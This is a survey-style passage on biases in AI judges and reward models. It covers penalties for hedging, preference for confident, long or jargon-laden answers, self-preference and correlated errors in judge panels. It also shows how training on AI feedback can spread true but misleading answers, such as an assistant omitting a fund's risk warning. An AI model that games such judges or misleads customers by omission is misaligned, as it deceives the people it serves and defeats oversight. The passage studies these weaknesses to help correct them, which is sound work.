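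GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one model's correct answers when they were stated plainly, but only 73.7% when they included a hedge. For Llama 3 8B, a much smaller judge, the acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Both judges also rejected more of the wrong answers when these were hedged, so hedges mainly made the judges more likely to mark any answer incorrect. Confident phrases had much smaller effects, and GPT-4 Turbo's judgments hardly changed with either hedges or confident phrases.

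Nine people did the same task on 100 of the questions, with three people judging each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on confident ones and 87.0% on hedged ones, a difference of one verdict in 300. These figures combine correct and wrong answers. Measured the same way, GPT-4o's accuracy over the full set fell from about 90% to about 80% when the answers were hedged.

Nine people is a small group, though a ten-point fall would probably have shown up. A bigger limitation is that the participants only had to check whether an answer matched the reference, and nobody asked them which version they would rather receive.

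When people choose the answer they like better, they seem to dislike hedges slightly. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets and found that raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. A reward model trained on those datasets penalized hedges far more heavily. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. It scored plain openings at 4.03 on average and hedged ones, such as "I think it's", at −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 implies that 99.7% of raters would prefer the plain opening. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the model scored openings with no answer after them, but the difference in size is striking.

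### What an unbiased reward model would prefer

Newer reward models have the same weakness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, first set out how a reward model that is capable of a task should rank four kinds of answer. If C is a correct answer stated directly, I is an incorrect one stated directly, and + U marks the same answer with an expression of uncertainty, the rewards should satisfy:

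r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

Every correct answer should score at least as high as every wrong one. A direct answer is more useful than a hedged one when both are correct, but hedging makes a wrong answer less harmful because it prompts the reader to check.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Four were at or near the top of a public ranking, and the fifth was the older model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. Each answer read either "The answer is X" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

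All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong answers, the reverse of the ordering's last step. They often got the middle step wrong too. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Training an assistant on such scores would reward it for dropping "I'm not sure" whether or not it knows the answer.

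### Newer models as reviewers

Reward models are often small, and a large, recent model prompted as a judge might be less swayed by tone. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once in confident and once in cautious language, with instructions to leave the claims, evidence and length unchanged. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10, with a rating above 4.5 counted as an acceptance.

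| Reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Cautious version rated higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

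All six models favored confident writing, though to very different degrees. Gemma and Qwen almost never changed their decision between the confident and cautious versions of a paper, but only because they accepted nearly everything. Some of the other models' changes were noise. Gemini's ratings of the same paper varied by more than a point between repeated reviews, which helps explain why it also accepted many papers only in their cautious version.

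Caution lowered the models' ratings more consistently than confidence raised them. All six models rated the cautious versions below the original papers, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly above the originals. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues inserted hedges into the confident versions without changing the surrounding text, ratings from GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini fell.

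The cautious versions were quite extreme, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words against 1.5 in the originals. Human reviewers might have marked them down too, but none read the rewrites. A hedge can also change a claim, since "the method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy". The cautious versions scored 0.895 on an automatic check of factual consistency, against 0.965 for the confident ones, but removing the hedges and emphatic words raised their score to 0.935.

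On the original papers, Claude's ratings agreed more closely with human reviewers' ratings (0.882) than the reviewers' ratings agreed with one another (0.835). A developer who validated Claude in the usual way, by measuring its agreement with people, would not have noticed its sensitivity to tone.

People and models can also split in similar proportions. In one pair of answers in *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human judges recognized that one answer was more qualified and the other more direct. Five of the seven preferred the direct answer, as did 13 of 21 models. One pair proves little, but it shows that a grader can notice a qualification and still prefer the more direct answer.

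### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models on five features other than confidence that could mislead a grader: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Vagueness is especially relevant to misleading truths. For example, "The fund takes a broad approach to long-term growth" is hard to call false, but it gives the customer no information about the risk.

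Long and short answers usually differ in content too, so simply comparing them can't show whether a grader responded to the length or the content. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore built counterfactual pairs, which are meant to differ in only one feature. To test jargon, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add technical terms, then rewrite the result to remove them. They compared these two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any traces of rewriting should appear in both and cancel out.

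They measured skew, the share of pairs in which a grader prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share of pairs in which a model's choice differs from that of most people. A model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. For example, if people prefer the vague version in only the first 50 of 100 pairs and a model prefers it in only the last 50, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

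Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. On vagueness and jargon, the models' choices differed from people's in more than half of the pairs.

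The researchers also correlated each feature with the graders' choices. A positive correlation means a grader tends to choose the answer with more of the feature. The correlation averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time when asked in a general prompt which answer was better, compared with about 50% for people. The judges disagreed most with the human majority about length and vagueness.

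Some of the conflict is noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, and average agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery. Random votes by three people would average 75%. Different raters would often have produced the opposite majority on those two features, so even a perfect model would have conflicted with many of the majority votes. Agreement was highest on vagueness (85.7%), but the three raters for that feature were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing.

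### How a slight tilt becomes a rule

A reward model can end up with a stronger preference than the people whose votes trained it. In a sample of the training data for these reward models, when only one of two answers used jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one used list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

If two answers differed only in jargon, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the first figure would give the one with jargon a reward advantage of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. That small advantage accurately reflects the votes. But a reward model used to pick the better answer chooses whichever scores higher, so between otherwise equal answers it would pick the one with jargon every time, even though people preferred it only about 54% of the time.

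Training an assistant can further exaggerate the preference for jargon. Developers usually use a setting called β to limit how far training moves an assistant from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(reward gap/β). With a β of 0.02, a reward gap of 0.18 multiplies the odds of the answer with jargon by about 8,000. Real training stops well short of that optimum but moves the odds in the same direction.

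A model may also learn to favor a feature that only accompanies what raters liked. Raters in the training data slightly favored answers with jargon, yet people mostly rejected jargon when the counterfactual pairs isolated it. Perhaps the training answers with jargon also showed more expertise, and raters liked the expertise. Jargon is easier for a model to detect than expertise, so the model may have learned to favor jargon instead.

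This account doesn't explain why the reward models preferred longer answers. The training votes were skewed towards lists and jargon, but on length they were much like the votes on the test pairs, where most people chose the shorter version. The reward models may have picked up their preference for length from the language models they were built on, or from combinations of features that the analysis didn't separate.

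### When the longer answer deserves to win

A preference for long answers isn't always a bias, because the extra words may contain a fact that the shorter answer omits. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this by cutting answers short, and reports that all five of its models usually preferred the complete version, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00. When the extra length was only filler, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked the longer answer down, while other models still tended to favor it.

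AI judges can pick the longer of two summaries far more often than the shorter one, even when the difference in length is small. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 science articles and four AI judges compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge picked a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers made every summary about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won 57%. Thirteen words are enough to add a caveat such as "but it could lose half its value in a year", so some of the longer summaries may have deserved to win. The study did not have people compare the summaries.

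At least one older AI judge seems to favor length more than people do when comparing long answers to questions. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with people's choices on 419 answers, and in 248 of those cases (59%) it chose a long answer where people had preferred a short one. If length had made no difference to these disagreements, the share should have been nearer half.

Newer judges may have largely overcome length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured it in 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a common set of chatbot questions, and found almost none, with every judge below 0.011. But the study used only one set of grading instructions and one way of measuring length, and it warns against generalizing.

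Some newer reward models overcorrect for the bias toward long answers. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems. Each pair had an incorrect solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one of about the same length. The researchers then replaced the correct solutions with wordier correct versions, averaging 477 words. The oldest model chose the correct solution more often when it was wordy. Several of the newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward length, chose it less often when it was wordy.

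When answers are true but misleading, a grader's bias against length may be worse than a bias towards it, because it gives an assistant a reason to leave out warnings. A bias towards length will sometimes reward padding, but it won't discourage warnings.

### People who follow confident answers

People without an answer key are also easily swayed by confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked online workers, who weren't told about the instructions, to mark the errors. The researchers also marked some of the answers themselves for comparison. The workers missed more factual errors when an answer sounded confident. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

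Workers' quality ratings also correlated with assertiveness ratings, at 0.68. Good answers may simply sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that confidence caused the high ratings. But it is consistent with the behavior of the annotators described earlier who chose the more firmly defensible of two deceptive answers.

An answer can seem confident even if it doesn't mention certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the start of an assistant's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. In Grice's terms, a plain statement implies that the speaker has good grounds for it, so an assistant that leaves out its doubts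 can mislead people with a true answer.

Accurate hedges help people judge how far to trust an answer. *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (Steyvers et al., 2024) found that people overestimated a model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence.

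Longer explanations don't reliably protect people either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more confident after reading an AI's explanation of its prediction, but their accuracy barely changed (49.8% before and 48.8% after). But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people were less likely to trust a wrong answer when they were given both its merits and its weaknesses.

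These results probably differ from the steady 87% in the test with an answer key because the nine participants in that test had the reference answer and could ignore the tone. Hosking and colleagues' workers had to find the errors themselves, and it was easier to judge by confidence instead. GPT-4o marked hedged answers down even with the reference answer, which is the best evidence that models were once more easily swayed than people with the same information. Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with current judges. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable models to show a bias against hedges here, are already several versions old.

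### Correcting a biased reward model

Developers can try to remove these biases by adding training examples that contradict them. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers from the original training data and had GPT-4o add a feature such as jargon to the answer that people had rejected. They then trained the reward model further on these edited pairs. Its average rate of conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

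Most of that gain came from vagueness, where conflict fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. Conflict also fell by 3.4 points for length and rose by 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, but with only 100 pairs, these smaller changes could be due to chance.

Fein and colleagues tried a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, **h**, and computes the score from it. The researchers averaged these lists over many hedged answers and over the same answers without hedges, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction, **p**, that stands for hedging. They then removed that component from every answer before the model scored it:

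**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**

This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models, while their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The models still preferred the direct version when they had originally ranked the answers correctly, but now preferred the hedged version when they had ranked them wrongly.

In a related test, Fein and colleagues added the words "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between a model favoring high confidence and getting the question right. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, apparently because it removed useful information along with the bias. The method did not work for flattery, because the researchers could not make the models less willing to agree with users who were wrong without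 also making them less willing to agree with users who were right.

Both methods require a developer to know which bias to look for. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares corrections for several features in advance, and a program chooses among them for each new set of answers. On pairs of answers where style conflicts with people's preferences, this raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 18 percentage points, but only from about 33% to about 51%.

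### Where the pressure goes

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small assistant, Llama 3.2 3B, with one of the newer reward models. In some runs, they reduced the reward in proportion to the answer's length. The table compares runs without this length penalty to runs with the heaviest one.

| Measure | No length penalty | Heaviest penalty |
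|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the assistant stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the assistant also became more confident while getting many more trivia questions wrong. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, which indicates that the penalty caused both changes.

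Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They argue that hedges add words and reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, so under a length penalty the assistant can easily raise its score by dropping hedges. Shorter answers may also have left it less room to work out the facts, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. The experiment used one small assistant and one reward model, with four runs at each setting.

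A similar length penalty could easily lead a model to leave out the fund's risk warning. The heaviest penalty took 8 points off the reward per 100 tokens, so a 25-token warning would lower the reward by 2 points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the reward model would have to predict that at least 88% of raters preferred the version with the warning to make up for that loss.

A developer can't rule out bias substitution by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test collection, and differ only in the assistant's starting point. Every possible test score is the same in all four, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer, but the results after training differ. In the first case, the correction works cleanly. In the second, it improves the answers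 but shifts the assistant towards another bias. In the third, it shifts the bias without improving the answers, and in the fourth, it overcorrects and makes the answers worse.

The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias rather than shifted it. In five of them, answer quality fell in at least one setting. One of these was *One Bias After Another*, by several of the same researchers, although its method improved results with four of the five reward models they tried.

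They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different assistants, or to choose among many of their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. These measures would not show whether an assistant had stopped mentioning a fund's risks while everything it still said was true, so a developer would have to test for such omissions separately.

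## Whether judges favour their own writing and share each other's errors

Developers often use a model to judge answers written by the same model or a closely related one. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own or similar models' answers higher than their quality warrants. If a model left the risk out of the fund pitch because it gave the risk little weight, it may not penalise the omission when judging the answer.

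### When a higher score is a sign of bias

A judge may score its own answers higher than others' because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own answer with a gold judgment, an independent estimate of the answer's quality. In the hypothetical example below, each judge scores its own answer and a rival's out of 10, and neutral graders score the same two answers.

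| Judge | Judge's scores (own, rival) | Gap | Neutral scores (own, rival) | Gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 6 | +2 | 8, 6 | +2 | 0 |
| B | 6, 6 | 0 | 4, 6 | −2 | +2 |

Judge A looks biased but agrees with the neutral graders. Judge B looks fair but gives its own answer two points too many.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found the same confusion in real data. They had four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge answers to 194 prompts. Each model judged answers from another model in its family and from other families, but never its own. Counting ties as half a win, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a 62% win rate and other families' answers 46%, while the Yi judge did not favour Yi's answers. But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. Compared with how the other judges rated the same answers,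 the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. The bias was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

These models are old, but newer ones show a similar bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 places on average. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

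The benchmark is other models' rankings, so the result can't show whose ranking a doctor would accept. A model can also show this bias even if it doesn't favour answers for being its own. If it treats warnings as unnecessary, it will leave them out of its own answers and rank other answers higher for omitting them.

### Whether the preference is earned

Where answers are objectively right or wrong, researchers can check whether a judge's preference for its own work is deserved. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. When only one of two mathematics answers was right and the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own, that choice was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's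 was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

That 86% may partly reflect incompetence, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also fail to recognize the solution, whoever wrote it. To separate incompetence from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In their general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of beating a right one, on average. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only the 19-point difference could be self-preference.

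Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have found. More of it remained on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions and is the closest of these tests to misleading answers. Three small judges still favored their own inferior answers there by 9 to 12 points. However, three other AI models decided by vote which answers were inferior, and they may share misconceptions with the judges.

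Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before deciding. But Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter control, found that reasoning had mixed effects and made some Qwen judges more biased.

### Recognizing one's own text

An early explanation was that models favour their own text because they recognize it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with news summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, both exceeded 90% accuracy, and their preference for those summaries rose roughly in line with their accuracy.

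The researchers also labeled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary now labeled as theirs. On the other, the labels made no clear difference.

This work is now mainly of historical interest, and later results are evidence against recognition as the main cause of the bias. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. When Ansari and colleagues told their judges who had written each answer, which should have made recognition easy, the bias fell slightly.

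### Preferring familiar wording

A judge may instead favour text that resembles its own writing, without identifying the author. Researchers measure this resemblance with perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the words in a text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that AI judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it.

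Awuni and colleagues found that, on average, a judge gave each successive token of an answer a probability of about 50% when the answer came from a model in its own family, and 25% when it came from an unrelated model. After they controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge, judges' bias towards their own family shrank by 61%. This is consistent with familiar wording causing much of the bias, though models in the same family may share other traits that go along with wording.

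Models trained on a judge's answers can also pick up its familiar habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on 30,000 answers from either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had GPT-4o and Gemini judge these student models. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The leakage score is the average of the two judges' excesses, each calculated for the judge's own student.

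| The judge's relation to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The leakage score was close to zero when the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. When asked to pick out their own students' answers, the judges did no better than guessing. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

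In the version of the experiment most relevant to AI feedback, students learned from the teachers' preference labels instead of the teachers' answers, and leakage was only 5.2%. A developer who trains an assistant on a judge's verdicts should therefore expect less of this bias than one who trains it to imitate the judge's writing, though many developers do both.

### Making the same mistakes

A judge can also approve a wrong answer because it would have given that answer itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A model that uses its own answers to grade another model will mark their shared mistakes as correct.

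Models from the same company had more errors in common, but company names don't reliably show which models share errors. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity between models affects their verdicts as judges. Their measure of similarity, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement, which they define as how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would give the same answer. Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

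Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as right 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had answered 51% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks than accuracy alone would explain to models whose errors were more like their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

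These correlations don't prove that similarity to the judge raised a model's marks, because nobody varied that similarity to see whether the marks changed. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Better judges may therefore miss fewer errors but be more likely to miss the same ones as each other.

### Omissions that writer and judge share

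None of these studies measured self-preference on answers that are true but misleading. What follows is an inference from their results.

Suppose a customer asks whether they could lose money in a fund, and the assistant replies, "It holds only government bonds." The reply is true but implies that the customer's money is safe, although such bonds can lose much of their value when interest rates rise. A judge that wrongly treats government bonds as safe will identify this implication but accept it as true. Giving the judge documents would help only if they mentioned the risk.

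A judge can also pass the reply even when it has learned that bonds fall in value. If it would have left the same fact out of its own answer, it won't identify the reply as incomplete. Telling the judge to ignore authorship wouldn't help, because it would still apply the same criteria for what an answer should include.

Self-preference is probably less of a risk when an assistant omits something because of its instructions or training than when it does so out of ignorance or habit. The assistant selling the high-risk fund had information about the risk and a reason not to mention it. A judge built on the same model has no such reason, and may flag the omission if it is prompted to consider what the customer would believe.

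A developer could test this with pairs of matched answers like those described for the fund, one misleading and one sound. Each model would write some of the misleading answers, and every model would judge all of them. A judge that favours its own writing would detect its own misleading answers less often than other judges detect those same answers.

### Judges from other families, and panels

Advocates of AI judges can reply that a developer need not use a related judge, which is a good answer to the concern about favoritism. Leakage was small when the judge came from a different series, and a judge unrelated to either candidate has no family member to favor. Ansari and colleagues likewise recommend panels of judges from several families.

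Changing families does much less about shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two judges each miss 30% of misleading answers. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same 9%. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, which would raise that share to 16.6% and 14.5% respectively. Choosing the second judge from another family would therefore let the pair catch about two more of every hundred misleading answers. If that judge missed 35% instead of 30%, the share missed by both would rise to 16.2%, removing nearly all of the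 benefit.

Their measurements on 15 open-weight models show equally little benefit from pairing models from different families. When a simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal activity, two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%).

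Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth depends on the average correlation between their errors, φ:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

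With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Keeping only the best judge from each model family reduced the effective votes to 1.93, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies.

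*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which together provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Varying the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

An earlier study by Verga and colleagues found that panels of small, varied models beat a single large judge. Kohli explains that they compared panels with an average judge. In Kohli's own tests, the best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two others. But a developer needs items with known answers to identify the best judge. Without them, a panel at least guards against picking a bad one.

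Voting also preserves any bias that all the judges share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of an answer's verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

### Whether people share fewer errors

Human raters share biases too. They overlook more errors in confident answers, and raters who haven't seen the seller's instructions all lack the same fact. People also favour those who resemble them. Goel and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which recruiters preferred applicants with skills like their own.

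Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence task, about twice as many as the models. But the comparison is biased toward people, because the answer key was the human raters' own majority view.

Forecasting provides a fairer standard because predictions can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites earlier research that found correlations of usually 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The people and models answered different questions, and raters who follow one company's guidelines under the same time limit may make more similar errors than independent forecasters. Still, the large gap suggests that a second human opinion usually adds more new information than a second model's. This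 fits the smaller overlap that Shi and colleagues found between people's errors and a model's.

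## What happens when AI labels replace human labels in training

An AI judge does little harm by passing one misleading answer. But developers train assistants on thousands of a judge's verdicts, so an assistant can learn any mistake the judge makes repeatedly.

### From written principles to a trained assistant

To train the fund assistant on AI feedback, a developer first writes principles, such as "Prefer the answer that gives the customer a more accurate picture of the fund." The assistant then writes two answers to each of several thousand customer questions. An AI judge reads the principles, the question and both answers, and picks one. The rest of training works as it does with human votes. The developer fits a reward model to the judge's choices and trains the assistant to score highly on it.

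Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because otherwise it may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. They also show that comparisons reveal only the difference between two answers' rewards. If two answers about a fund both omit its risk, the judge's choice between them can't teach the assistant to disclose it, even if the judge notices the omission.

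The early work on AI feedback is now mainly of historical interest. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used a language model to criticize and revise answers and to produce the data for a reward model. The aim was to make answers harmless, which is different from making sure they don't mislead. According to *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that AI feedback and human feedback performed similarly. If people's preferences decide which assistant is better, such a result is weak evidence about misleading but true answers, because people may like an answer that omits a risk.

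Developers rely less on preference labels than they used to. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, attribute this to the success of rewards based on things a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. But no simple program can check whether an answer will lead a customer to overestimate a fund's safety, so developers still need people or an AI judge to do that.

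Anthropic and OpenAI publish principles that cover true but misleading statements, and a developer can put such principles in a judge's prompt. The judge may apply them less well than a small test suggests. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge on a subset of 15 software repositories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

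### How selection spreads what a judge misses

Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers about the fund mislead by omitting the risk, and the rest disclose it. The judge gives every honest answer 7 out of 10. It catches 20% of the misleading answers and gives them 2, but it gives the other 80% an 8 because they are shorter and more confident. Misleading answers therefore average 6.8 (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8), slightly less than honest ones. A developer who looked only at the averages would think the judge favored honesty.

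But training depends on which answers score highest. In a simple method, the assistant writes several answers to each question and the developer keeps the one the judge rates highest. A misleading answer wins if at least one gets past the judge. Each answer has an 8% chance of being misleading and getting past the judge (10% × 80%), so with *n* answers, the chance that a misleading one wins is about 1 − 0.92^*n*. The table also includes results for a much better judge, which catches 90% of misleading answers.

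| Answers to choose from | Misleading winners, judge catches 20% | Misleading winners, judge catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 28% | 4% |
| 16 | 74% | 15% |
| 64 | 99.5% | 47% |

With the better judge, selecting from four answers reduces the share of selected answers that are misleading, but selecting from 64 raises it to almost half. Only one answer in a hundred is misleading and goes undetected by this judge, but a set of 64 will often contain one.

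The developer now trains the assistant to imitate the winning answers and repeats the process. Suppose the assistant learns to give misleading answers exactly as often as they appear among the winners. With the weaker judge and four answers per question, the share of misleading answers rises from 10% to 28%, then 64%, then 94%. With the better judge and four answers, it shrinks towards zero.

While misleading answers are rare, each round of training multiplies their share by about *n* × *m*, where *n* is the number of answers the judge chooses from and *m* is the share of misleading answers it misses. Misleading answers become more common if this product is above 1. The best method for finding omissions in medical notes missed 63% of them. At that miss rate, the product would be 1.26 with only two answers to choose from.

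This example assumes that the judge scores a misleading answer it fails to detect slightly higher than an honest one. That is plausible, because many reward models and some judges mark down hedges. A judge that gave extra credit for warnings would favor honest answers, even if it never flagged an omission. Real training is also more gradual, partly because of the penalty that keeps the assistant near its starting point.

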